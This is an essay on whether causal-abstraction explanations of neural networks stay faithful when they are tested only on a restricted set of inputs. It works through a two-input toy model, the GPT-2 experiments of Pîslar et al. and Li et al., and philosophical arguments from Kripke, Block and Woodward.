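The total version of the x₂ map goes wrong because it violates the "abstract invariance condition" discussed in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025). Under this condition, two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. For example, adding two types of cholesterol into one total violates it if one type raises the rate of heart disease and the other lowers it. The total map sends both (0, 0) and (1, 0) to Y₁ = 0, although M outputs 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The partial map satisfies the condition because it has only one pair for each value of Y₁.

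To avoid discarding every abstraction that violates the condition, Xia and Bareinboim propose treating the high-level value as a probability distribution over the low-level values that map to it. Suppose we do this for Y₁ = x₂, using the frequencies of the inputs. If all four inputs are equally common, the output is 1 half the time whether we set Y₁ to 0 or to 1, so we correctly find that X₂ has no effect. If only equal inputs occur, setting Y₁ to 1 always gives an output of 1 and setting it to 0 gives 0, so X₂ appears to control the output completely.

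#### When the alignment map can't exist

So far we have chosen the map from X₃ to Y₂ by hand. In Remark 47, Geiger and colleagues instead derive such maps from the inputs. They run M on an input and record X₃, then run M\* on the translated input and record Y₂. The map sends the first value to the second.

With the x₂ rule and equal inputs, the construction gives a consistent map from X₃ = 0 to Y₂ = 0 and from X₃ = 1 to Y₂ = 1. But on (1, 0), X₃ is 1 and Y₂ is 0, so X₃ = 1 would have to map to both 1 and 0. The map is then not well defined, and Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction relation doesn't hold for such an alignment. One unequal input is therefore enough to reject the x₂ rule before any swap. A researcher who skips the construction and only compares outputs after swaps would get an IIA of 8 out of 16 on the full domain, but wouldn't learn that no consistent alignment map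 exists.

### Two alignments or two networks

Including all four inputs settles the question for M because there are only four. The exchange in the comments on *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* concerns a problem that adding inputs doesn't settle.

The model M⁺ from that exchange, which matches M on the inputs 1 to n and departs from M\* on input n + 1, has the same equations as M except at the output:

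$$\text{output of } M^{+} = \begin{cases} \text{output of } M & \text{if the input is at most } n,\\ c & \text{if the input is } n+1 \text{ or more.}\end{cases}$$

Here c is any value that doesn't translate to M\*'s output for n + 1. The commenter's original version attaches a serial number to each input. The altered model ignores serial numbers up to n, but for higher ones it adds 1 to every part of its result.

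In the two-input example, we know the low-level model M, including the equation X₃ = X₁, and are choosing between two alignments of it. The input (1, 0) refutes the x₂ rule. In the n + 1 construction, we have one explanation but don't know which of two low-level models we have. Testing input n + 1 would rule out this M⁺, but another model could agree with M up to n + 1 and differ at n + 2. With infinitely many possible inputs, no finite test rules out every such model, so we have to rely on assumptions about which models are plausible.

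The two cases also differ in their graphs. Under the wrong alignment, M\* has an arrow with no corresponding path in M. In M⁺, the special rule makes the output depend directly on the input, and if M\* is a chain with an intermediate variable, it has no arrow for that dependence. Requiring a low-level path for every high-level arrow would therefore expose the wrong alignment but not M⁺. M⁺ would fail only the converse requirement, a high-level arrow for every low-level path, which is too strict for dense networks.

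### When two causes never vary apart

The two-input example lacks what researchers who infer causes from observational data call positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines this as the condition that the action under study has some chance of happening at each set of confounder values found in the population. A confounder is a variable that affects the outcome and is also associated with the supposed cause. If we want the effect of X₂ on M's output, X₁ is a confounder. Positivity would then require some of the runs with X₁ = 0 to have X₂ = 1, and none do.

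Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, show why this matters. With x₁ as the observed confounder, the usual formula for the probability of output y under do(X₂=x₂) is

$$\Pr(y \mid do(x_2)) = \sum_{x_1} \Pr(y \mid x_2, x_1)\,\Pr(x_1).$$

For X₂ = 1, the sum includes the probability of each output when X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 0. That combination never occurs, so we can't estimate this probability from the data. A model that copies X₁ to its output and a model that copies X₂ would produce identical data, but if we set X₂ to 1 while X₁ is 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Chen and Darwiche prove that most causal effects can't be identified without some positivity constraint.

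We can't require every combination of *all* the variables to occur. X₃ always equals X₁ in M, so a run with X₁ = 0 and X₃ = 1 is impossible without an intervention. Chen and Darwiche point out that positivity constraints can conflict with deterministic relationships like this one, and a neural network consists almost entirely of such relationships. For our purposes, it is enough that every combination of X₁ and X₂ has a non-zero probability.

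The remedy depends on why the combinations are missing. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) distinguishes structural violations, such as a protocol that forbids a treatment above a certain age, from random ones, where a small sample happens to contain nobody in some category. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are two draws from a larger set of inputs, the violation is random, and more sampling should eventually produce an unequal pair. More sampling won't help if the explanation covers only equal inputs by stipulation, because the violation is then structural.

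Randomizing the treatment guarantees positivity by design, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes. Here, that means setting X₁ and X₂ by separate coin flips. A medical researcher may not be able to randomize a treatment for ethical or practical reasons, but randomizing the inputs to a network takes one line of code. The only obstacle is a decision to exclude inputs where X₁ and X₂ differ.

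The comparison isn't perfect, because the six original checks include interventions on X₃, whereas positivity concerns what we can infer without intervening. X₃ is downstream of both inputs, though, so intervening on it can't separate X₁ from X₂. A statistician with only the equal inputs would say that the effect of X₂ is unidentified, but the alignment satisfies Definition 33 with a partial map, whichever of the two inputs we take Y₁ to be.

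## What can be said for accepting agreement on the limited inputs?

Someone may say that M copies its second input, but mean this only for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The explanation gives the right value for every variable on both inputs, and a defender of causal abstraction can hold that this is enough to make it faithful. On this view, failing on (1, 0) doesn't count against the explanation, just as failing in Boston doesn't count against a tide table for Dover.

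### Claims with a stated scope

Every finding about a language model rests on particular inputs and interventions. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should say which ones. In their view, a claim should specify the quantity it is about, the interventions behind it, the hypotheses the evidence can't distinguish (its "equivalence class") and the conditions under which the result carries over to other settings.

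Their running example is refusal. Suppose that changing the activations at one layer makes a language model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The narrower claim is still true and useful, and a failure on new jailbreaks wouldn't refute it because it covers only the tested conditions.

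Geiger and colleagues make a similar concession in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If we only want to explain one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, they find it "hard to imagine how we could demand more" than causal abstraction provides. They add that this is rare, since we usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training. That is a reason to want a broader claim, but it doesn't make the narrow one false.

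Some methods calculate the scope within which an explanation can be trusted. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) start from an explanation of a model's decision on a single example and look for the largest hypercube around that example throughout which the explanation still meets a chosen standard with high probability. The hypercube is a region in which every input feature can vary by up to a fixed amount.

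Stating the scope isn't enough, though. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the alignment map can be any function, then under a few assumptions every algorithm counts as an input-restricted abstraction of every network. So a defender also has to limit the permitted maps. Such a limit wouldn't exclude the wrong alignment in the two-input example, because its map just reads off X₂, X₃ and X₅, which is about as simple as a map can be.

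### Rules that work on typical inputs

The hand-built network that compares two pairs shows why demanding agreement on every possible input would be too strict. Its inputs have been 0 or 1 so far, but the same weights work with any numbers. With other numbers as inputs, d₁ is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and d₂ is the distance between x₃ and x₄.

Take the input (1, 0, 200, 0). Both pairs are unequal, so the output should be 0. But d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 200, which gives y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, the output for "only one pair is equal". If both pairs are unequal and d₂ is the larger distance, the network makes this mistake whenever

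$$d_2 - d_1 > 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2), \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad d_2 > 199\,d_1.$$

This can't happen with whole numbers from 0 to 199, so the explanation in terms of B₁, B₂ and C holds on every input in that range and under every interchange intervention. It would be odd to say that the network doesn't really compare the pairs in (1, 0, 1, 1) because it goes wrong on (1, 0, 200, 0).

Trained networks have many such weak points. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can easily find adversarial inputs, chosen to make a model fail, for models that do well on standard tests. They conclude that a good test score doesn't establish the competence the test was meant to measure. A reader who commented on *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argued that if a network has learned a mechanism that works with high probability on the inputs it receives,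 we want to be able to describe that mechanism even if someone can construct exceptions. This means allowing an explanation of typical behaviour to fail on untypical inputs.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss a network that follows the pair-comparison algorithm except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. A high-level model that includes this exception matches the network perfectly and is, strictly speaking, the one the network implements. But the model without the exception may explain more. It is simpler, may be a better guide to predictions, and lets us say that the network *misrepresents* that pair. If we insisted on agreement on every input, we would have to write every exception into the explanation, and a language model might have endlessly many.

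### The condition "x₁ = x₂"

The same reader suggested that explanations with a narrow scope should come with an explicit condition on the inputs. In the two-input example, M\* should carry the condition "x_1=x_2".

Stating the condition that inputs must meet for the abstraction to agree with the model is more informative than giving an average score. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 99% doesn't show which inputs account for the 1% of failures. Someone who knows the condition can check whether each input meets it before relying on the explanation.

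Jørgensen replied that the condition would be enough for M\* to make correct predictions, but not for M\* to be a good mechanistic explanation of M on those inputs.

The half about predictions concedes too much. The input (0, 0) satisfies the condition, but M\* still predicts the wrong output if we set X₂ alone to 1. To exclude this case, the condition has to require both that X₁ and X₂ start out equal and that no intervention changes one without the other. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for the interventions to be part of the claim.

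With the longer condition, M\* predicts everything correctly, but so does the same chain with Y₁ standing for X₁, or for the AND or the OR of the two inputs. These four readings form an equivalence class, so the evidence supports only what they have in common, which is that M outputs the value that X₁ and X₂ share. This is true, and a defender can accept it. But the condition makes the explanation exact only if we also give up the claim that M copies its second input, which is the part Jørgensen objected to.

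If we keep that part, his reply seems right. The condition limits which inputs M receives and has no effect on how M is wired, so X₃ still takes its value from X₁. Jørgensen doesn't define a good mechanistic explanation in the reply, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a standard that includes being causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. "X₂ rather than X₁ sets X₃" gets the cause wrong. And under the longer condition no permitted test could refute it, so the condition protects the false part of the explanation from the only evidence against it. (Why the wiring should matter to someone who cares only about these inputs is a further question, which turns on what mechanistic understanding is for.)

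The reply doesn't also have to rule out explanations of typical behaviour. The condition "no number above 199" lets each of the hand-built network's four inputs vary while the others stay fixed, so we can still test every link in the explanation. The condition "x₁ = x₂", however, removes the variation needed to test the link from Y₁ to Y₂, so a wrong cause can go undetected.

The hypercubes of Dhurandhar and colleagues avoid this problem because a cube lets every feature vary independently. Any cube that contains both (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the features take only the values 0 and 1, a certificate that covers both original inputs must therefore also cover the two inputs on which the wrong explanation fails.

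### Different explanations for different inputs

Researchers have started to build restricted domains into their methods, partly because middling IIA scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that if 70% of swaps succeed, the hypothesis might be mostly right or completely misleading. Work from 2020 and 2021 dealt with this by looking for the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction held perfectly. Pîslar et al. consider that approach too rigid because it counts a single failed swap as total failure.

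One proposal is to use several high-level models at once, each covering some of the inputs. For a network that adds X, Y and Z, a combined model could represent the network as adding X and Y first when X is at most 3, adding Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and computing the whole sum in one step when X is above 6. For each input, the variables of the models not in use take a null value.

"Computes the whole sum in one step" is what they call the trivial model. It makes no claim about intermediate steps, so it is perfectly faithful and explains nothing. This allows them to define the strength of a combined model as

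$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{number of all inputs}}.$$

One can always gain faithfulness by moving difficult inputs to the trivial model, at the cost of strength.

To assign the inputs, they draw a graph for each hypothesis, with one node per input. The edge between two inputs has weight 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one and 0 if it fails in both. A greedy algorithm starts with the best-connected inputs and adds more while the average weight stays above a chosen level of faithfulness. The hypothesis that covers the most inputs is assigned them, and the process repeats on the rest. In a small worked example with eight inputs, the weights for one hypothesis add up to 8 out of a possible 28, or 29%. Keeping only five inputs raises this to 45%.

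#### Results on GPT-2 small

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, after training it to perfect accuracy on two tasks. The arithmetic task was to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 inputs. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to align each hypothesis with the network. DAS learns a rotation of a layer's activations so that some of the new coordinates behave like the high-level variable.

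Up to layer 4, X, Y and Z could be located as separate quantities. By layer 11, only their complete sum could be. In the layers between, every hypothesis except the trivial one was only partly accurate. "X and Y first" did better than the other two orders of addition, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y. At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, the difference disappeared.

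The second task, with 64 possible inputs, was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y). A network could evaluate this expression from the inside out, or first use De Morgan's laws to rewrite it as X ∨ ¬Y. The results at layer 10 were as follows.

| Required faithfulness | Single hypotheses | Combined hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% of inputs or fewer | 75%, and 88% for one combination |
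| 0.8 | all inputs | all inputs |

The same hypothesis could cover all 64 inputs if at least 80% of swaps had to succeed, but at most half of them if every swap had to succeed. An analyst who reported only the first result would miss how few inputs the hypothesis explains perfectly.

However, perfect faithfulness on the chosen inputs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the algorithm chose them for passing the same swaps that produce the score. The strength is more informative, since it shows how many inputs the algorithm kept. The algorithm also returns a list of inputs rather than a condition, such as "x₁ = x₂", that a reader can understand and apply.

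### Sorting inputs by where an explanation works

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, try to get from the list to the condition. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly. A failed swap then points to a problem with the explanation and not to an ordinary mistake by the network.
2. Find a candidate alignment for a high-level variable, for example with DAS.
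3. Swap the aligned activations between every pair of inputs, and connect two inputs if the swap works in both directions. Then look for large groups, or "buckets", in which nearly all pairs are connected. The threshold in their experiments was 98%.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and use it to find out what the inputs in each bucket have in common.

The toy logic task gives GPT-2 small six symbols, t₀ to t₅, and defines three true-or-false values from them: o₁ is true if t₂ and t₄ differ, o₂ if t₀ and t₅ differ, and o₃ if t₁ and t₃ are the same. After training, the network correctly output o₅ = (o₁ ∧ o₂) ∨ o₃ 99.7% of the time.

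Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude hypothesis with only one variable, the answer o₅. DAS found a place in layer 7 where swaps succeeded about 78% of the time. When they sorted the inputs, o₁ ∧ o₂ was false in the well-explained bucket and true in the other.

The formula explains this because o₅ equals o₃ when o₁ ∧ o₂ is false, so a part of the network that holds only o₃ appears to hold the answer. If it holds exactly o₃, then after a swap the network combines the source's o₃ with the base's value of o₁ ∧ o₂, while the hypothesis predicts the source's o₅.

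| o₁ ∧ o₂ in the base | o₁ ∧ o₂ in the source | Predicted output | Network's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | source's o₃ | source's o₃ | always |
| true | true | true | true | always |
| false | true | true | source's o₃ | if source's o₃ is true |
| true | false | source's o₃ | true | if source's o₃ is true |

If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent and each is true half the time, 13 out of 16 swaps (81%) should succeed, which is close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. Their separate search for o₃ led to the same place in the network.

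They responded by adding o₄ = o₁ ∧ o₂ to the hypothesis as a variable. A second round, starting from a partial match for o₄ in layer 5, separated o₁ from o₂ in the same way. They concluded that the network computes (o₁ ∧ o₂) ∨ o₃ rather than (o₁ ∨ o₃) ∧ (o₂ ∨ o₃), although the two formulas always give the same answer. Here, accepting that a hypothesis worked on only some inputs helped them find a better one.

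#### Two language models

The method also found structure in models that Li and colleagues hadn't trained. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a particular container. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the position of the sentence. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked for the first three sentences and the last one but failed for the six in between.

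A classifier given only the position of the sentence selected unseen prompts on which 90% of swaps succeeded. A classifier that used the model's internal features, extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into many rarely active features), reached 98%. The boundary therefore holds beyond the prompts used to draw it, although the unseen prompts came from the same template.

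The other test looked for the part of the activations in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city. Swaps succeeded only 14.3% of the time on held-out examples. Sorting produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with a success rate of about 98%. The hypothesis did badly on the rest.

Those 98% figures should be read with caution, because swapping "English" for "English" isn't supposed to change anything, and activations with no influence on language would pass too. The toy logic task has the same problem in the bucket where o₁ ∧ o₂ is true, because the correct answer there is always "true". Restricting the domain can raise the score by removing the cases in which the hypothesis predicts a change.

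### Errors that leave no trace in the data

The two-input example is small enough to sort by hand. Under the wrong alignment, where Y₁ stands for X₂, swapping X₃ between two of the four possible inputs fails exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ in the source. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are therefore interchangeable with each other. They form the well-explained bucket, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are left over. A classifier with access to both inputs could then learn the rule "x₁ = x₂", the condition Jørgensen's reader proposed.

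This result is useful because it shows where the explanation fails, and the pattern suggests that someone has confused X₁ with X₂. But the method labels (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the inputs on which the explanation is faithful, which Jørgensen denies. And if those are the only inputs we have, they form a single bucket, and we get no hint that anything is wrong.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with the adder. Suppose again that the network adds the second and third numbers first, while the hypothesis says that it adds the first and second. A swap then succeeds exactly when the first number minus the third is the same in both inputs. With numbers from 1 to 10 there are 1,000 inputs, and only 6.7% of swaps succeed, too few to accept the hypothesis for all inputs. Sorting splits the inputs into 19 buckets, one for each possible difference. The largest bucket contains the 100 inputs whose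 first and third numbers are equal, and on these the false hypothesis has an IIA of 100%. If a dataset happened to contain only such inputs, the method would have no failures to sort.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general limit with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. They also point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in a text dataset, no analysis of that data can recover either one separately. Li and colleagues acknowledge the related restriction that their method works within a task and a candidate explanation the researcher has already specified. It sorts the inputs it receives but doesn't identify missing ones.

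In the toy logic task, the failures that exposed the mistake came from inputs on which o₁ ∧ o₂ was true. Without those inputs, o₅ and o₃ would always have been equal, as X₁ and X₂ are, and swaps would have succeeded close to 100% of the time. Li and colleagues would have had no reason to look further and would have located the answer in a part of the network that holds only o₃. Anyone who accepts the argument from scope without qualification has to call that explanation faithful.

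## Why hold that mechanistic understanding concerns more than input and output?

Someone who will only give M the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) can predict its outputs from a two-row table without knowing its mechanism. X₁ and X₂ are equal on both inputs, so it may seem pedantic to insist that X₃ takes its value from one and not the other.

But suppose she wants to make M smaller. She believes that M copies its second input, so she deletes the connection from X₁ to X₃, which leaves X₃ at 0 on every run. On (1, 1), the output changes from 1 to 0. She was wrong about where X₃ gets its value, even though the six original checks already covered this input and this state when they included do(X₃=0) on (1, 1).

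### The argument in four steps

Jørgensen's case against the wrong alignment takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out how a network computes its outputs.
2. Knowing how a network computes its outputs helps us predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. If we find that a network adds its two inputs, we can predict its output on any new pair.
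3. Under the wrong alignment, M\* is a false account of how M computes its output, because X₃ copies X₁ and not X₂.
4. So M\* is unfaithful to M, even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all the values match.

If a faithful explanation has to be right about how the network computes its output, steps 1 and 3 are enough to reach the conclusion without step 2. Step 2 gives a reason to care how the network computes its output. Anyone who relies on step 2 alone is arguing that M\* predicts badly, and a defender can answer that nobody offered M\* as a guide to (1, 0).

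Step 2 also needs a qualification, because how far we can predict a network's output depends on how much of its mechanism we know. Knowing that the hand-built network compares two pairs lets us predict its output for whole numbers up to 199, but leads us to predict the wrong output for (1, 0, 200, 0). Someone who also knows about the factor of 0.99 in its last layer can predict that output correctly too.

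Step 3 is the controversial one. It assumes that, beyond the facts about which values the variables have, there is a fact about where X₃ gets its value on (0, 0). In M, the equation X₃ = X₁ supplies this fact. A defender of the wrong alignment must therefore hold either that the equation gives no information about the run on (0, 0), or that a faithful explanation may contradict the equation.

### Wrong on these inputs or wrong on others

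Jørgensen mainly objects that M\* misdescribes what M does on (0, 0) and (1, 1), but he also points out that M\* makes false predictions on (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the comments, he said that faithful mechanistic explanations and generalisation are closely related.

The false predictions are evidence that the explanation misdescribes M. M uses the same equations on every input, so if each link in the explanation were right on (0, 0), each would also be right on (1, 0), and the prediction would be right too. The prediction on (1, 0) is wrong, so at least one link is wrong, and it was already wrong on (0, 0).

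This inference needs the premise that the mechanism works the same way on all the inputs. We can build a model for which that isn't true. Let E be 1 if X₁ and X₂ are equal and 0 if not, let the output copy X₃ as before, and let

$$X_3 = E \cdot X_2 + (1 - E)\cdot X_1.$$

This model, S, outputs x₁ on all four inputs, exactly as M does, so "it copies its second input" fails on (1, 0) and (0, 1) for S too. But on (1, 1), E is 1, so S multiplies the value of X₁ by 0, and the 1 that reaches X₃ comes from X₂. For that run, the description leaves out X₁'s role in setting E but is right about where the copied value comes from.

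So a failed prediction outside the restricted domain doesn't prove that an explanation was wrong inside it. To conclude that it was, we also need a reason to think that the network processes both groups of inputs in the same way. We have that reason for M because we can read its equations, but we would have to look for one in a trained network, which may process some inputs differently from others. Pîslar and colleagues' combined models allow for this possibility.

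### Is a mechanism just behaviour on more inputs?

A harder objection is that if a difference in mechanism only ever shows up on new inputs, an "intensional" difference may just be an extensional difference over a wider domain. Jørgensen shows that M\* is wrong by pointing to (1, 0), an input on which M and M\* give different outputs. M\* agrees with M on two inputs and disagrees on the other two, which we could say without mentioning mechanisms.

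Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein, first published in 1982, gives this objection some force. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sums up its central problem. Suppose I have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now have to work out 68 + 57. I answer 125. A sceptic asks how I know that by "+" I didn't always mean a different function, "quus", for which the answer is 5. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes the function as

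$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 (57²) pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. I can't use my past sums to show the sceptic which function I meant because, as Kripke writes in a passage Sider quotes, "I gave myself only a finite number of examples instantiating this function."

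"Take the first number" and "take the second number" are a simpler version of plus and quus. The input (1, 0) distinguishes them, but for any finite list of inputs, there are other pairs of functions that agree on the whole list, as with M and M⁺. If "mechanism" only means "outputs over a wide enough domain", no finite set of tests could establish a mechanism, and the only flaw in the test of M\* is that it covered few inputs.

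#### Programs that agree on every input

Quicksort and mergesort count against this objection because they work differently yet return the same list on *every* input, so widening the domain would not separate their outputs. The difference between them has practical consequences. On 1,024 different numbers that are already in order, a quicksort that compares the first element of each list with the rest makes 1,023 + 1,022 + … + 1 = 523,776 comparisons, while mergesort makes 5,120, in ten rounds of 512. Someone who knows which algorithm a program uses can predict these counts before running it.

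The models M and S give a second example, closer to the dispute. They agree on all four possible inputs, but if we fix E at 1, S outputs x₂, and M has no variable we could fix to get the same effect. On the input (1, 1), the value at X₃ comes from X₂ in one model but not in the other, and comparing their outputs would not reveal this difference, even over all possible inputs.

One could reply that the number of comparisons is another output, and that do(E=1) is another input. We can talk this way, and if we count every intervention as an input and every internal value as an output, any difference in mechanism that an intervention could reveal becomes an extensional difference. But this doesn't help defend the wrong alignment, because the enlarged domain includes do(X₂=1) on (0, 0), where M\* fails. The defender would still need a reason to exclude that intervention.

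#### Block's machine

The best-known argument of this kind is about intelligence. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. The view applies even to systems that always behave alike and *would* still have done so if their inputs had been different.

Block imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation of up to an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so an enormous team of programmers could, in principle, list all the strings in which one party's replies make sense. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine picks a string that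 begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything anyone could type in the hour. Block nevertheless gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Testing more conversations wouldn't expose it, because the list covers them all. A longer test might, but for any given length the programmers could have prepared a longer list. (Block admits that he hasn't quite shown that the machine could duplicate the responses of a real person. He thinks the programmers could get round this by working from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha.)

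We can do the same to M by replacing it with a table of four entries, one per input. The table gives the same outputs, but it can fail in ways that M can't. If we overwrite the entry for (1, 0), the other three outputs stay the same. In M, the value of X₃ is 1 on both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so any change to how the output depends on X₃ affects both inputs or neither.

Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, Block's example doesn't establish psychologism. But the argument about M depends only on a much weaker premise, that looking up a reply is a different process from composing one. That premise is true whether Block or Ben-Yami is right about intelligence.

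Block doesn't think that every difference in processing matters to intelligence. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work differently. One species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language. Block thinks it would be chauvinistic to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. But an explanation of *how* the Martians draw inferences would be false if it put the translation step in the wrong species, even if the two species always said the same things.

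### Whose restriction is it?

We can also answer the objection without comparing whole programs. The equation X₃ = X₁ gives X₃ a value whenever X₁ has one, and X₂ doesn't appear in it. We can run M on (1, 0) without adding anything to M, and the output is 1. Similarly, the weights of a trained network determine an output for any list of numbers of the right length. The restriction to (0, 0) and (1, 1) comes from the analyst, who examined those two inputs or decided that only those two would count.

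This makes a network easier to deal with than the speaker in Kripke's problem. The sceptic challenges me to find any fact about myself that shows I meant plus. But if a network has only ever received numbers below 57, we can look inside to see whether it adds or "quadds". A simple network for quus could compute the sum s = x + y, set a variable g to 1 if both numbers are below 57 and to 0 if not, and output

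$$g \cdot s + 5\,(1 - g).$$

When the inputs are 7 and 4, s is 11, g is 1 and the output is 11. If we intervene with do(g=0), the output becomes 5. An ordinary adder has no variable like g, so the two networks already differ internally when they compute 7 + 4. This internal difference is why their outputs differ on new inputs such as 68 + 57.

Describing this network as an adder when it computes 7 + 4 would leave out g but correctly describe the addition. The wrong alignment of M is a more serious error because it includes a step, from X₂ to X₃, that M doesn't have.

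Looking inside a system doesn't answer everything Kripke's sceptic could ask. For example, an eight-bit adder can only represent whole numbers from 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 above that, so it gives 200 + 100 as 300 − 256 = 44. We can predict this output from the wiring, but whether it is a mistake in addition or the correct value of a different function depends on what we take the circuit to be for. In M, by contrast, whether X₃ gets its value from X₁ or X₂ doesn't depend on what we take M to be for.

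The sceptical solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein relies on agreement over something like a restricted domain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that a community can legitimately say that a speaker means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with theirs in enough cases. A defender of M\* can't rely on this solution, because it is meant for cases where there is supposed to be no further fact to appeal to, and M has such a fact in the equation for X₃.

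#### Which untested inputs matter

An input isn't a fair test of every explanation just because the network gives an output on it. The hand-built network also gives an output on (1, 0, 200, 0), but it seemed unreasonable to reject the pair-comparison account of small numbers because of that output. We need a reason to treat (1, 0) differently.

The explanation that M copies its *second* input distinguishes X₂ from X₁, and this distinction has consequences only if X₁ and X₂ can differ. Adding the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation doesn't change this as long as M\* still singles out X₂. By contrast, the claim that a network compares pairs of numbers below 200 doesn't depend in this way on what happens at 200.

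Treating (X₁, X₂) as a single variable would remove the untested input (1, 0), which this reply depends on. But X₂ would then no longer be a separate variable, so we couldn't name it as the cause.

### What if X₂ had been different?

Woodward (1997) holds that explanations trace patterns of counterfactual dependence, and that explanatory relations must in principle support interventions. On this view, a good explanation of a single run also covers what would have happened if things had been different.

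On (0, 0), M outputs 0. Here are four ways in which that run could have gone differently.

| Change to the run on (0, 0) | M's output | Output if M copied its second input |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone becomes 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ alone becomes 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both inputs become 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ becomes 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original checks cover only the last two rows, but all four rows concern what the output of the run on (0, 0) depended on. For Woodward (2000), the truth of such claims depends on what would happen under a manipulation, even if nobody carries it out. On this view, the explanation fails as an account of the run on (0, 0), and we don't need to describe the failure as a bad prediction about some other input.

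The philosophers Hitchcock and Woodward add that a manipulation is an ideal intervention on a supposed cause only if any influence it has on the effect goes through that cause. Changing the input from (0, 0) to (1, 1) isn't an ideal intervention on X₂, because it also changes X₁, which affects the output by a separate route. So the two permitted inputs don't properly test whether X₂ causes anything.

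On Woodward's account, a relationship can have exceptions, or hold only over a limited region or period, and still be explanatory if it is stable under a relevant range of changes. Stability comes in degrees, and Hitchcock and Woodward connect the degree of stability to explanatory depth. They hold that one explanation can be deeper than another if it lets us answer a greater range of what-if questions.

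This gives us a principled way to accept some explanations of limited scope without accepting M\*. The pair-comparison account of the hand-built network explains its behaviour within a limited range, because it holds under many changes to the inputs as long as the numbers stay below 200. Hitchcock and Woodward require a generalisation to be stable under at least one intervention before it explains anything. The supposed relationship "X₃ copies X₂" doesn't hold under any intervention that changes X₂ alone, so by this standard it isn't even a shallow explanation.

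Causal abstraction's notion of intervention comes from the same tradition as Woodward's account of explanation, so it is hard for a defender of causal abstraction to reject that account and settle for a summary of what M did on two inputs.

### True claims that explain little

Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt Woodward's general approach but reach a milder verdict than Jørgensen's. They distinguish whether a system implements an algorithm from whether saying so explains anything. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can re-describe its variables, using some permitted class of translations, so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the re-described system. They intend this as a minimal requirement and accept that many true claims of implementation explain very little.

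They illustrate the gap with a circuit that does the pair-matching task in an odd way. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄. A variable D₁ records whether A₁ and A₂ are equal, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. Another variable, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. The circuit never computes separately whether A₃ and A₄ are equal.

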